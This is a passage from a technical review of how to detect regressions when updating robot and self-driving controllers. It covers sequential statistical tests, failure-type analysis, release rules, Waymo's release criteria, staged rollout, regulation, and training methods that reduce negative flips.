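| Fixed plan | 2,000 | 500 |
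| STEP with pass/fail results | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE with partial progress | 598 | 286 |
| Older anytime-valid test (WSR) with partial progress | 604 | 260 |

N-SCORE needed 70% fewer runs than the fixed plan in simulation and 43% fewer on robots. Most of its additional saving over STEP came from the richer scores, since the older test did about as well when it used them. In the apple task, no pass/fail test reached a decision within 50 runs of each policy, while scoring partial progress allowed a decision after 29.

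Scoring partial progress also means comparing average progress, which can rise while the success rate falls. Suppose the old version finishes a task in 80% of runs and achieves nothing in the rest, so its average score is 0.8. The new version finishes in only 60% but gets 90% of the way in the rest, for an average of 0.96. A comparison using N-SCORE would correctly show that average progress had improved, although the robot now fails to finish twice as often. A team should also test the success rate.

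### Several candidates at once

Developers often have more than two versions to compare, such as several candidates from different training runs. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction would leave each pair with only 1/45 of the permitted error. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the permitted error more efficiently. It runs an N-SCORE test for each pair and, once a pair is decided, passes that pair's share of the error on to the undecided pairs. It also chooses which policy to run next, so that clear cases don't use up robot time.

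AnyRank can start with a guess about the ranking, for instance from a simulator, and uses it to decide how to divide the allowed error at first. A bad guess may require extra runs, but the chance of a wrong ranking still stays within the limit. The gain from a good guess can be small. In a towel-folding test on real robots, AnyRank needed 195 runs with a good guess and 204 without one.

The evaluation of AnyRank also used recorded results from LBM 1.0 and from RoboArena, in which many laboratories test general-purpose policies on their own robots. For four RoboArena policies, AnyRank needed about half as many runs as the Bonferroni method to rank them fully. With seven policies and 5,106 runs, it could separate the two weakest from the rest but could not rank the top five. RoboArena's own leaderboard method, based on people's preferences between pairs of runs, always gives a complete order.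 After 1,200 runs it placed a policy called PG-Diff above π0-FAST, but AnyRank placed π0-FAST above PG-Diff when given all the data.

N-SCORE is enough for comparing one old version with one new version on a single overall score. There is only one pair, so AnyRank has no error share to pass on.

### Testing for a loss

STEP and N-SCORE, as the researchers describe them, look mainly for evidence of improvement. If they find none, the new version may be equal or worse, or the team may have done too few runs. A team looking for regressions has to restate the hypotheses. With μ as a version's average score and m as the non-inferiority margin, the choices are:

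| What the team wants to show | Assumption it has to reject |
|---|---|
| The new version is better | μ_new ≤ μ_old |
| The new version is worse | μ_new ≥ μ_old |
| The new version is worse by less than m | μ_new ≤ μ_old − m |

To show that the new version is worse, the team can simply swap the two versions in either test. AnyRank already tests each pair in both directions. Ruling out a loss of m or more takes a small change to N-SCORE's formula, which becomes

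X → X × [1 + ξ × (r_new − r_old + m)]

Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and both versions succeed every time. With ξ at its maximum of 1, each pair multiplies X by 1.05, and X passes 20 after 62 pairs. The rule of three gives nearly the same answer, 3/0.05 = 60. But with ξ at 1, a single new failure would cut X by 95%, so a team that expects any failures should use a lower ξ and plan for more runs. STEP's current stopping rules assume equal success rates, so it would need new ones for a margin.

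Even with the right hypotheses, all three methods compare averages over the starting conditions the team includes. If the retrained arm gets better with cups and equally worse with glasses, a test on the mixture will find no difference. The team has to test glasses separately, which takes many more runs if the loss is small in absolute terms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 10% in the chance of dropping a wine glass, a one-sided test with a fixed number of runs needs a little over 100 runs of each version. At three minutes per run, that is more than ten hours on the robot for one kind of glass, so the team will have time for such a test only for the failures it fears most.

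## Finding which conditions and failure types got worse

To decide what to fix, an engineer with a list of new failures still needs to know what they have in common, such as the stopped buses in the invented driving example. A common feature suggests which part of the software to examine and where else the car is likely to fail. With hundreds of failures, as in *DriveAnchor*, finding common features takes a systematic method.

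A team can group failures by the conditions in which they happen or by what goes wrong. For the retrained table-clearing arm, grouping by conditions might show that most new failures involve transparent objects near the table's edge, while grouping by what goes wrong might show that the gripper usually closes too high. The conditions help the team decide what to test next and where to restrict the robot, and the type of failure helps it find the movement to repair. Most diagnoses need both, since a condition can lead to several types of failure, each of which can also occur in other conditions.

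### Estimating results that a version never produced

CoCoMagic's learned rules are one way to describe the conditions in which a version does worse, but they rely on tests that both versions ran. Stankiewicz and Kobilarov (2021), in *Identifying Performance Regression Conditions for Testing & Evaluation of Autonomous Systems*, present a method that works even if the two versions never ran the same scenario. Each scenario is a list of numbers, such as the speed and distance of another vehicle, and each run gets one score. All values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a higher score is better. The method has five steps:

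1. Fit one model to the old version's results and another to the new version's. Each model can then predict its version's score in any scenario.
2. Use the new version's model to predict its scores in the scenarios that the old version ran, and the old version's model to predict its scores in the scenarios that the new version ran.
3. In each scenario, subtract the old version's score from the new one's. One of the two scores is measured and the other is predicted.
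4. Keep the scenarios where the difference is negative.
5. Group these by how much the score fell, and then by how similar their conditions are.

The models are quantile random forests. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the results. Each tree sorts a new scenario into a group of similar scenarios with known scores. Unlike an ordinary forest, which averages those scores, a quantile forest keeps all of them, so it can also estimate how widely the score might vary. Stankiewicz and Kobilarov use the middle value as the prediction and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as its lower and upper bounds.

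Suppose the old version scored 0.80 in a scenario that the new version never ran. The model predicts 0.70 for the new version, with bounds of 0.45 and 0.85. There are then three possible differences to work with:

| Assumed score of the new version | Difference |
|---|---|
| Lower bound, 0.45 (pessimistic) | −0.35 |
| Prediction, 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Upper bound, 0.85 (optimistic) | +0.05 |

The optimistic bound would exclude this scenario, because it keeps only those in which the new version probably did worse even if its score was at the top of the model's plausible range. The resulting short list of well-supported deteriorations suits a team with little time to investigate. The pessimistic bound prioritizes the largest possible deteriorations, but it also flags some scenarios only because the model's predictions for them are uncertain. Those scenarios are good places for more tests, particularly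 if a failure there could hurt somebody.

Even the optimistic bound produces some false alarms. If an update changed nothing and the bounds were accurate, about 2.5% of scenarios, or 50 out of 2,000, would still show a negative difference. Grouping helps because false alarms tend to be scattered across the conditions, while a real fault is more likely to produce many negative differences close together.

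The researchers group scenarios by their conditions using DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins scenarios with enough close neighbours and leaves isolated ones out. They don't have to specify the number or shape of the groups in advance. When calculating the distance between scenarios, they give more weight to conditions that affect the predicted change. They measure a condition's effect by shuffling its values and checking how much worse a forest's predictions become. This weighting can hide rare faults. For example, if the sun's height matters only near stopped buses, it may have little effect on the predictions overall, and the method may merge low-sun and high-sun scenarios into one group.

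A group of negative differences may not be a group of new failures. A score that falls from 0.95 to 0.85 may still be a pass, so the groups have to be checked against the team's failure threshold.

### Synthetic tests and a vessel that avoids ships

The researchers first tested the forests on artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. They generated pairs of random functions to stand in for two versions of a controller. Each function had several plateaus of high or low scores with sloping edges, plus a little random noise. They varied the numbers of conditions and samples, and averaged the results of ten studies for each combination.

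Predictions became less accurate with more conditions and fewer samples. The quantile forests had smaller errors than Gaussian process models, a common alternative, in every combination, though a neural network did slightly better with large samples. Only about 1 to 2% of the forests' predictions fell outside bounds that should miss 5%, so the bounds were wider than necessary. This makes the optimistic list more trustworthy but also more likely to leave out real deteriorations.

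The two functions in each of these test pairs were generated independently, so they differ over large areas, whereas a typical update may damage one small area and leave the rest unchanged. In his doctoral thesis, *Path Planning and Performance Evaluation Strategies for Marine Robotic Systems*, Stankiewicz (2022) also says he left the grouping step out of the synthetic evaluation because deciding which groups are correct is more subjective. The tests therefore support the predictions but not the groups that an engineer would read.

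Stankiewicz and Kobilarov also applied the method to navigation software for an uncrewed surface vessel, which must avoid other ships under the international collision rules. The planner in Stankiewicz's thesis compares possible paths by penalizing them for straying from the planned route, risking a collision and breaking the rules. It considers only course changes of at least 30 degrees, so that other ships can see what the vessel is doing.

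This kind of software can easily get worse in a narrow set of conditions. Suppose an update gives more weight to staying on the route. The vessel might still give way in most encounters but turn too late when a fast ship crosses from the right. The method should then find a group of negative differences in encounters with fast ships and similar crossing angles.

Stankiewicz reports that his full testing framework, which also searches for failures of a single version, found several types of unexpected failure in the planner. This is evidence that the framework can find faults in working software, but nobody knows how many it missed, because there is no complete list of the conditions in which such software performs badly.

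### What is lost without pairing

Being able to compare versions on different scenarios is useful if the old results come from a search. Stankiewicz's search favours scenarios that are unlike those already tested, that should produce a low score, or whose score is hard to predict. It therefore concentrates on the weaknesses of the version it is testing, so searches on two versions will end up with different scenarios. Comparing on different scenarios also lets a team use stored results from an old version it can no longer run, provided the test harness hasn't changed.

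But one of the two scores in every comparison is then a prediction, and prediction errors can look like effects of the update. If the old version happened to do unusually well in one run, the model will predict a more ordinary score for the new version, and the scenario will appear to have got worse. Matched random seeds no longer help. The predictions are least reliable where a version has few results. If the old version never encountered a stopped bus, its model will estimate a score from other stopped vehicles, and the difference between versions will be little more than a guess.

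The team should therefore check each group with paired runs on new scenarios, some inside the group and some just outside it. If both versions have already run the same scenarios, the team can skip the predictions and group the measured differences.

A result from the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated housework, shows why fresh paired runs are needed. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) compared their 2026 entry with the 2025 winner. Across the 50 tasks in both contests, the average share of goals achieved rose from 0.260 to 0.371. Only cooking bacon got significantly worse, falling from 0.757 to 0. In seven of the ten 2026 test scenarios, the bacon tray was on a lower fridge shelf, about 41 centimetres below its position in every training demonstration.

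Larchenko and colleagues think the tray's position probably contributed to the drop. The position can't be the whole explanation, since the other three scenarios also scored zero. The time limit was also 25% shorter than the year before. Running the 2025 system on the 2026 scenarios, with the same time limit, would show how much of the drop came from the new policy.

### Grouping by what went wrong

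*RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares types of failure across successive versions of a manipulation policy. Failures are of the same type if they stop at the same step of a task and follow the same pattern, such as a gripper hovering over a bell without pressing it. An AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reviews a sample of failed runs and identifies the recurring types. For each type, it writes a detector that finds those failures in recorded runs and a recovery program that completes the failed step in simulation. The researchers then retrain the policy on the successful recoveries and the original demonstrations.

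For each type, they measured the share of runs that failed because the policy never recovered from it. These are the results of the first round of retraining on three sets of simulated tasks:

| | Success rate | Failure types | Became rarer | Did not become rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin | 79% → 90% | 98 | 84 | 14 |
| RoboCasa | 79% → 88% | 48 | 29 | 19 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 23% → 29% | 22 | 14 | 8 |

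Some failure types became much rarer, such as hovering over the bell, which fell from 69% of runs in that task to none. But 41 of the 168 types did not become rarer. Qi and colleagues give totals only for the types that fell and plot each type's rates separately, so the 41 include both types that stayed level and types that rose.

Of those 41 types, 25 had each caused fewer than 5% of runs to fail before retraining. With 40 to 50 runs per task, one more failure raises a rate by 2 to 2.5 percentage points, so small rises among these types could easily be chance. The other 16 had each caused at least 5% of runs to fail. Seven of them were on BEHAVIOR-1K, out of 20 types there that were that common before retraining. Gains were less consistent in the second round. Average success rose on both RoboTwin and RoboCasa, but 36 of 86 types on RoboTwin and 10 of 29 on RoboCasa did not become rarer.

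A falling rate can also hide new failures of the same type. Suppose the old and new versions of the table-clearing arm run the same 200 scenarios, and the team records the type of every failure:

| | New version passes | New version drops the object | New version takes the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 150 | 9 | 1 |
| **Old version drops the object** | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| **Old version takes the wrong object** | 8 | 0 | 4 |

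The number of drops fell from 28 to 15, but nine of the ten new failures are drops, so the team should still investigate how the new version grips. The top row shows these new drops, while a list of failure rates by type would suggest that dropping was no longer much of a concern.

### Labels written for the old version

Both rounds of RoboCoEvo compare two policies using detectors based on the earlier policy's failures. If retraining creates a new type of failure, there may be no detector for it.

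Qi and colleagues found that the detectors became less accurate after the policies were retrained. The detectors identified the correct failure type in 94 to 97% of failed runs of the original policies. For the retrained policies, this fell to 54% on BEHAVIOR-1K, 60% on RoboTwin and 72% on RoboCasa. After the agent revised the detectors, their accuracy returned to between 93 and 96%.

This casts some doubt on the falling rates in the first round, because a detector that misses failures makes that failure type look rarer. On RoboTwin, failures that the detectors attributed to the targeted types fell from 18.8% of runs to 6.0%, while unexplained failures rose from 2.1% to 4.0%. Even if every unexplained failure after retraining belonged to a targeted type, those types would account for only 10.0% of runs, so they became rarer overall. The same calculation is inconclusive for BEHAVIOR-1K, where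 attributed failures fell from 62.9% of runs to 54.2%. Adding the 16.7% of runs with unexplained failures after retraining gives 70.9%, which is higher than the original 62.9%.

Revising the detectors without rescoring the old runs makes the old and new results hard to compare. In the second round on BEHAVIOR-1K, the share of runs in which a targeted failure type occurred at any point rose from 69% with the original detectors to 82% with the revised set. The rise may therefore reflect better detection, additional failure types or a change in the policy's behaviour.

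A team can avoid both problems by mixing the failures of the two versions, hiding which version produced each one, and defining the types from the whole collection. It then applies the final labels to all runs of both versions. If the runs are recorded in enough detail, the team doesn't have to run the old version again. It should also keep a category for failures that fit no type, and watch its recordings whenever the category grows.

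### Why dexterity failures stayed high

People can assign the labels too. Larchenko and colleagues reviewed ten tasks from both years of the BEHAVIOR Challenge and recorded why runs failed. Full success on these tasks rose from 20% to 36%. If a failure had several reasons, they divided it equally among them, which is why the counts are not whole numbers:

| Reason | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterity, mostly inaccurate picking up and placing | 29.8 | 32.2 |
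| Steps in the wrong order | 13.0 | 6.7 |
| Robot fell | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Robot got stuck | 2.8 | 0 |

The labels helped connect improvements with likely causes. Many of the ordering errors in 2025 came from training demonstrations in which the human operator kept moving the robot after finishing the task. The team cut those endings for 2026. It also changed how the policy controls the robot's torso, so that the policy could no longer command postures that never occur in the demonstrations. The torso change is consistent with the smaller number of falls. But the team changed many other things at the same time and did not test these two changes separately.

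Dexterity failures did not decrease, although the researchers saw the new policy recover better from mistakes in handling objects. The way failures were counted may partly explain this. A run that failed because of both poor ordering and poor dexterity counted as half a failure for each. Once the ordering is fixed, the same run counts as a whole dexterity failure, even if the robot handles objects exactly as before. Larchenko and colleagues' explanation is that fewer runs now end early, so more of them reach the steps that require precise handling.

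### Failures that the old version never reached

RoboCoEvo measured this effect in a task called canning meat. The robot has to take a jar out of a cabinet, open its lid, fetch a sausage and put it in the jar. The table shows how far the runs got:

| | Original policy | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar still in the cabinet | 51% | 12% | 3% |
| Jar taken out, lid still closed | 24% | 40% | 18% |
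| Lid opened, sausage reached | 24% | 48% | 79% |
| Task completed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After the first round, the share of runs that ended with a closed lid rose by 16 percentage points because far more runs got as far as the lid. A report on failure types would list this rise among the biggest deteriorations, although the policy had not become worse at opening lids. Of the runs in which the robot took the jar out, about 50% ended with the lid closed under the original policy, 45% after the first round and 19% after the second.

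Comparing these percentages is still not entirely fair, because the old version may have taken the jar out only in the easier scenarios, and each version may leave the jar in a different position. A better test is to save the simulator's state just after the robot takes out the jar, in runs of both versions, and then run both versions from each saved state. If the new version opens the lid reliably from the old version's states but not from its own, the way it now places the jar is probably causing the lid failures.

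Whether a failure at the lid is new depends on the scenario and the test oracle. If the scenario is the whole task and the oracle checks whether the robot completed it, the failure is inherited, because the old version also failed, at an earlier step. By that definition, canning meat has no new failures, since the original policy never completed the task. If the scenario starts with the jar already on the table, the failure is new only if the new version is more likely than the old one to fail from that point.

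Whether a failure counts as new can depend on whether the oracle checks for harm. Suppose the old version of the table-clearing arm always failed to lift a wine glass, while the new version lifts it and then drops it. An oracle that checks whether the glass reached the tray records an inherited failure, but one that checks whether the robot broke anything records a new failure, because the probability of a broken glass has risen from zero.

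## From the comparison to a release decision

Once a team has confirmed the update's new failures and knows which conditions cause them, it has to decide whether to release the update. The decision is hardest if the update would reduce total harm but add a danger that the old version didn't have.

In a hypothetical example, a robotaxi fleet drives two million miles a week and injures 50 people a year. An update would prevent 12 of those injuries, mostly in crashes at junctions. But the new version sometimes drives past stopped school buses, which the old one never did, and the team expects this to injure two children a year. Total injuries would fall from 50 to 40 a year.

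### Does the lower total justify release?

The argument for release is that ten fewer people would get hurt each year. It depends on three assumptions that critics can dispute: that the forecast is about right, that an injury counts the same whoever suffers it, and that the only alternative is to keep the old version.

The forecast of two injuries is uncertain because it depends on how often the cars meet stopped buses, how often they drive past, and how often a child is then in the way. The last number may be little more than a guess, since Waymo knew of no collisions in its own school-bus case. The update would still do more good than harm until bus injuries reached 12 a year, six times the estimate, so this argument for releasing it depends on the estimate being accurate to within a factor of six. The old version also has a record on real roads, while the forecast for the new one comes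 largely from simulation. One unexpected failure is a reason to suspect others that the test suite doesn't cover.

The harm also falls on different people. Drivers and passengers at junctions benefit, while children near buses face the new risk. This shift can't be decisive on its own, because nearly every update shifts some risk and a ban on doing so would block nearly all of them. The 12 people hurt under the old version didn't agree to their risk either. But it matters whether the people affected can protect themselves, and a young child who expects traffic to stop for the bus mostly can't.

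In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Waymo researchers Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) discuss a related dispute over whether to judge a driving system by its total outcomes or by its conduct in single events. They call this a false choice and want companies to use both kinds of measure. Collecting both is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether to release an update that improves total outcomes while worsening conduct in one situation.

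A third objection is that people and other software rely on the old behaviour. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, note that a voice assistant seems worse to users when it suddenly misunderstands a familiar request, and that they notice its better overall accuracy only over time. Similarly, a crossing guard who has watched the cars stop all year may step out sooner in front of one. Defenders can answer that people and software adapt, and engineers can retest the modules that depend on a changed one, but a pedestrian doesn't know which version a car is running.

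The weakest assumption is that the team must choose between the two versions as they stand. It could release the update but keep the cars away from school-bus routes when the buses run, much as Waymo kept its cars off roads that were likely to flood. That would preserve most of the benefit. The team could also repair the fault before release. If the repair took four weeks, the delay would allow about 0.9 injuries that the update would have prevented and avoid about 0.15 that it would have caused. Releasing at once would still lead to fewer expected injuries, but the difference is less than one injury, and the forecast may not be accurate enough to support a difference that small. The lower total is therefore a good reason not to reject the update permanently, but it is a poor reason to expose children to a known and serious fault when the team could avoid doing so.

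### Three release rules

It is safer to choose a release rule before the results come in, because a team that argues each case afresh can easily find a reason to release an update it has worked on for months. Three simple rules are to allow no new failures, to allow none above a set severity, and to limit the number of new failures in each scenario category.

Run-to-run variation affects them very differently. Suppose an update changes nothing, and both versions fail 1% of runs by chance. The team runs each version once on 1,000 scenarios, divided into 40 categories of 25. One failure in 20 is severe, and the category rule allows up to two new failures in each category.

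| Rule | Chance of rejecting the unchanged controller | Verdict on the school-bus update |
|---|---|---|
| No new failure | Over 99.9% | Reject |
| No severe new failure | About 39% | Reject, if driving past a bus counts as severe |
| At most two new failures per category | About 7% | Reject, if buses form a category and the test shows at least three |

The strictest rule won't work here because chance alone produces about ten apparent new failures. Even in a deterministic simulator, it would block most retrained networks, since retraining nearly always changes some results. It suits updates that shouldn't change the controller's behavior, such as comma's refactoring.

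The severity rule concentrates on the failures that matter most, but its result depends on how the team grades them. If the team grades by what happened in the run, a car that passes a bus and hits nobody is graded as harmless. Waymo grades the faults it finds by their worst plausible severity, according to Favarò and colleagues, and passing a bus with children around it would then rank near the top. The severity rule also places no limit on minor failures, so an update could block traffic in 100 new places and still pass.

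Category limits that allow for chance failures can also let through failures caused by the update. If the update raised the failure rate around stopped buses from 1% to 6%, the bus category would still pass about four times in five. Running more bus scenarios would help catch this, as would replacing the simple count with a non-inferiority margin.

The first two rules are more practical if the team repeats the ten or so suspicious scenarios, because it can then apply the rules only to confirmed failures.

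The best release rule seems to combine a ban on confirmed new failures above a set severity with a limit in each category for the rest. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a similar order for judging a single version. Prescriptive tests come first, and a single failure ends the evaluation. A system that passes then takes tests that weigh the likelihood of failures against their severity.

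### Waymo's published criteria

Waymo has described its release process in increasing detail. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that as the software, vehicles and service areas change, the company has to decide again whether its system is ready. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes running each candidate release on a set of simulated scenarios, some carried over from earlier releases.

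The twelve criteria in the 2025 paper by Favarò and colleagues combine several kinds of rule:

- In collision-avoidance tests, a candidate has to reach a minimum score in each group of scenarios. The scores compare it with a reference model, for example an attentive and unimpaired human driver.
- Waymo compares predicted collision rates, broken down by severity, with a human benchmark. It also checks whether they have got worse since earlier releases.
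- For priority traffic rules, it compares measures such as the success rate per encounter with set targets.
- A separate review covers situations that could cause serious injury.

Most of these standards come from outside the software, so the old version is only one of several points of comparison. The collision-avoidance scores can also hide a new failure because Waymo grades each group as a whole.

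No criterion automatically overrides the others. The specialists responsible for each method report to a steering committee, which makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. Favarò and colleagues write that a single event has blocked a whole deployment. They don't publish numerical targets, so outsiders can't work out how the process would treat the school-bus example. The paper came out in May 2025, about three months before the release whose vehicles drove past stopped buses.

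### Testing before deployment or rolling back afterwards

An experiment with a simulated robot measured what a pre-deployment test prevents and what it costs. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, trained a two-armed robot to insert a peg into a hole. Four learned policies took turns controlling it. Training ran for 13 rounds, and each round produced a candidate to replace the version in use. In rounds 5, 8 and 11, the researchers replaced the candidate with a damaged one, made by adding random noise to all the policies' weights. They compared three ways of handling candidates:

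1. Test first. The candidate and the current version each do 30 fresh runs, and the candidate goes into use only if its average reward is no more than 10% lower.
2. No test. Every candidate goes into use.
3. Rollback. Every candidate goes into use, but the previous version returns if the reward falls more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

The reward is a score for progress. Qin and colleagues used it because the robot succeeded so rarely that damage could leave the success rate at zero both before and after. With four random seeds, each method faced 12 damaged candidates:

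| | Damaged candidates stopped or reversed | Average change in reward in the round with the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Test first | 12 of 12 | +1.0% |
| No test | None | −14.5% |
| Rollback | 9 of 12 | −17.6% |

With the test, there was no loss on average. Its perfect record came from cases that were easy to catch, because the researchers had set the damage to cause losses well over the test's 10% limit, and the actual losses were between 16% and 36%. The experiment does not show how often the test would catch a loss of 8% or 12%.

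The test also rejected 22.5% of the candidates that the researchers had not damaged. The rate was zero for two seeds and 40% and 50% for the other two. Some of the rejected candidates may have been worse, since ordinary training can go wrong, so the figure is not a false-alarm rate. But a team using this test can expect to reject some sound updates.

Rollback didn't reduce the initial loss because it can act only after the reward has fallen. The difference between 14.5% and 17.6% is small compared with the spread of the results and could easily be due to chance. Recovery took about one round with or without rollback, because further training repaired most of the damage anyway. In one of the 12 cases without a test or rollback, the reward never returned to its earlier level.

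All three damaged versions that rollback missed came from the same seed. By the detector's measure, their rewards had fallen by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, all below the 15% trigger. In a further test with different amounts of noise, the trigger never fired at the lower noise levels, where average losses reached 12.7% for one seed. It also never fired on an undamaged version. A lower trigger would catch smaller losses but would fire more often by chance.

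Small losses can also add up, because the reference moves with the robot's performance. If four updates each reduce the reward by 10% and each stays in use for at least three rounds, the reward falls by 34% in total, but the trigger never fires.

Four seeds are very few, and adding random noise to every weight is a poor approximation of a real update, which may erase one skill and leave the others intact. Such an update could easily pass the test, because the test compares average rewards. The experiment supports testing before deployment when the damage is large and general, but it provides little evidence about rare new failures.

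The same study shows that a useless robot can pass a badly chosen criterion. Qin and colleagues built a filter to block unsafe actions and judged it by how many safety violations it prevented. On five of six tasks, it prevented 98% to 100% of them, mainly by discarding the robot's entire action on nearly every step. The robot completed none of the tasks with the filter on, although it had succeeded on only one without it. A release decision therefore has to depend partly on whether the machine still does its job. Waymo's criteria, for example, include one for improper stops and stranded cars.

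### Staged release

A company can limit the damage from failures its tests missed by giving the new version to a few vehicles first. Favarò and colleagues describe four release controls at Waymo: releasing in phases, capping the fleet's total mileage, dividing that mileage among cities, and excluding conditions such as dense fog. Extra monitoring during the first phase shows whether the cars perform as predicted.

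A staged release continues the comparison on real roads, but the runs can no longer be paired because no two cars face the same traffic. The fairest method is to choose at random which cars get the new version first, and to run both versions in the same city during the same weeks. If the new version is driven mostly in quiet suburbs, it will look safer than it is.

Suppose the update goes to 5% of the cars in the example fleet for a week, and they drive about 100,000 miles. A failure that occurs once in a million miles has only about a 10% chance of appearing in that week, but it would happen about twice a week across the whole fleet. By the rule of three, a week without a failure rules out only rates above about one in 33,000 miles.

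The company also has to count how often its vehicles pass stopped buses, because a small first stage would not reveal the danger through injuries. Two injured children a year is one per 52 million miles. Counting passes could reveal the danger if the monitoring software recognises stopped buses, but software that relies on the same perception module as the controller may miss a bus for the same reason the controller does.

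Driving more miles doesn't reveal a fault if the situation that triggers it doesn't arise. A first stage in July would meet hardly any school buses, and one in Phoenix would be unlikely to reveal a fault on icy roads. A small stage also tends to miss faults that need an unusual combination of events, such as a police officer who directs traffic and is then hidden by a van. To find such faults, the team has to rely on simulation and track tests, or repeat the staged release in each new city and season.

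Rollback is quick if the old software is still available and compatible with the vehicle, but it brings back every failure the update fixed, which in the example means 12 injuries a year. Qin and colleagues add that an older learned module may no longer suit its surroundings if they have changed since it was trained. A company should therefore retest the old version before relying on it. A temporary restriction may do less harm than a full rollback if the fault is confined to one situation.

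### What regulators ask for

International rules for driverless cars focus more on how a company manages safety than on a fixed test. A United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires an audited safety management system covering the driving system's full life cycle, and UN News (2026) adds that virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria. A company that bases a release on simulated comparisons would have to show that its simulator meets those criteria.

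According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said the draft relied more on safety management, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A separate regulation, UN No. 156, covers software update processes and management systems, according to its title in GlobalAutoRegs.

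A UN vehicle rule takes effect unless enough participating countries object within six months (European Commission, 2025). The EU then uses such rules in its approval system, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation, according to a legal text on EUR-Lex.

The United States helped draft a parallel text, a global technical regulation. The summary of it in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after deployment, and validation in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads. In January 2026, the US representative said the country intended to publish the draft for public comment.

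*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) reports that two older texts, EU Regulation 2022/1426 and UN Regulation No. 157, define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. The EU text gives net accident statistics as an example measure, but the review finds it unclear how a company should handle concerns that such statistics leave out. A controller can also meet a human baseline and still have a new failure, as Waymo's figure for pedestrian injuries illustrated.

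### Training that keeps the old version's correct answers

A team will have fewer hard release decisions if its training method preserves what the old version did well. Schumann and colleagues tested a simple way to do this for text classifiers, such as the part of a voice assistant that works out what a user wants. They continued training the old model on the old and new data together, then mixed the weights of the two models:

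mixed weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × new weight

The mixed model is the same as the new model when α is 0 and the old model when α is 1. Raising α preserves more of the old model's answers but eventually loses the gain in accuracy. In all but one of the researchers' experiments, some value of α above zero reduced the negative flip rate while keeping the target accuracy. The method cut new errors by up to a factor of three, and the mixed model takes no more computing to run than the original. The method can't help with a change of architecture, because both models must have the same structure.

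*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for image classifiers that have to learn new categories. During training, the method adds a fixed bonus to the new categories' scores. To classify an image from an old category correctly, the network then has to score that category above the new ones by a wider margin, which remains when the bonus is removed. To protect accuracy on the new categories, the network also learns from the old model and from a new one trained in the ordinary way.

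On ImageNet, the negative flip rate fell from 9.15% with ordinary training to 6.09%, while the overall error rate barely changed, from 32.88% to 32.76%. On CIFAR100, a smaller image collection, the negative flip rate fell from 14.04% to 9.26%. Both negative flip rates fell by about a third, so most new errors remained.

These methods are harder to apply to a controller than to a classifier. Recorded driving situations often lack the correct labels that photographs have, which the training method uses to determine which old answers to keep. A method that preserves all the old version's actions will preserve its failures too. A controller with mixed weights may also respond slightly differently from both of the versions it combines, so a team that tries several values of α should treat each mixture as a new version and compare it with the old one in closed-loop runs. The team should then test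 the chosen mixture on fresh scenarios, because the best of several candidates may have done well partly by luck.
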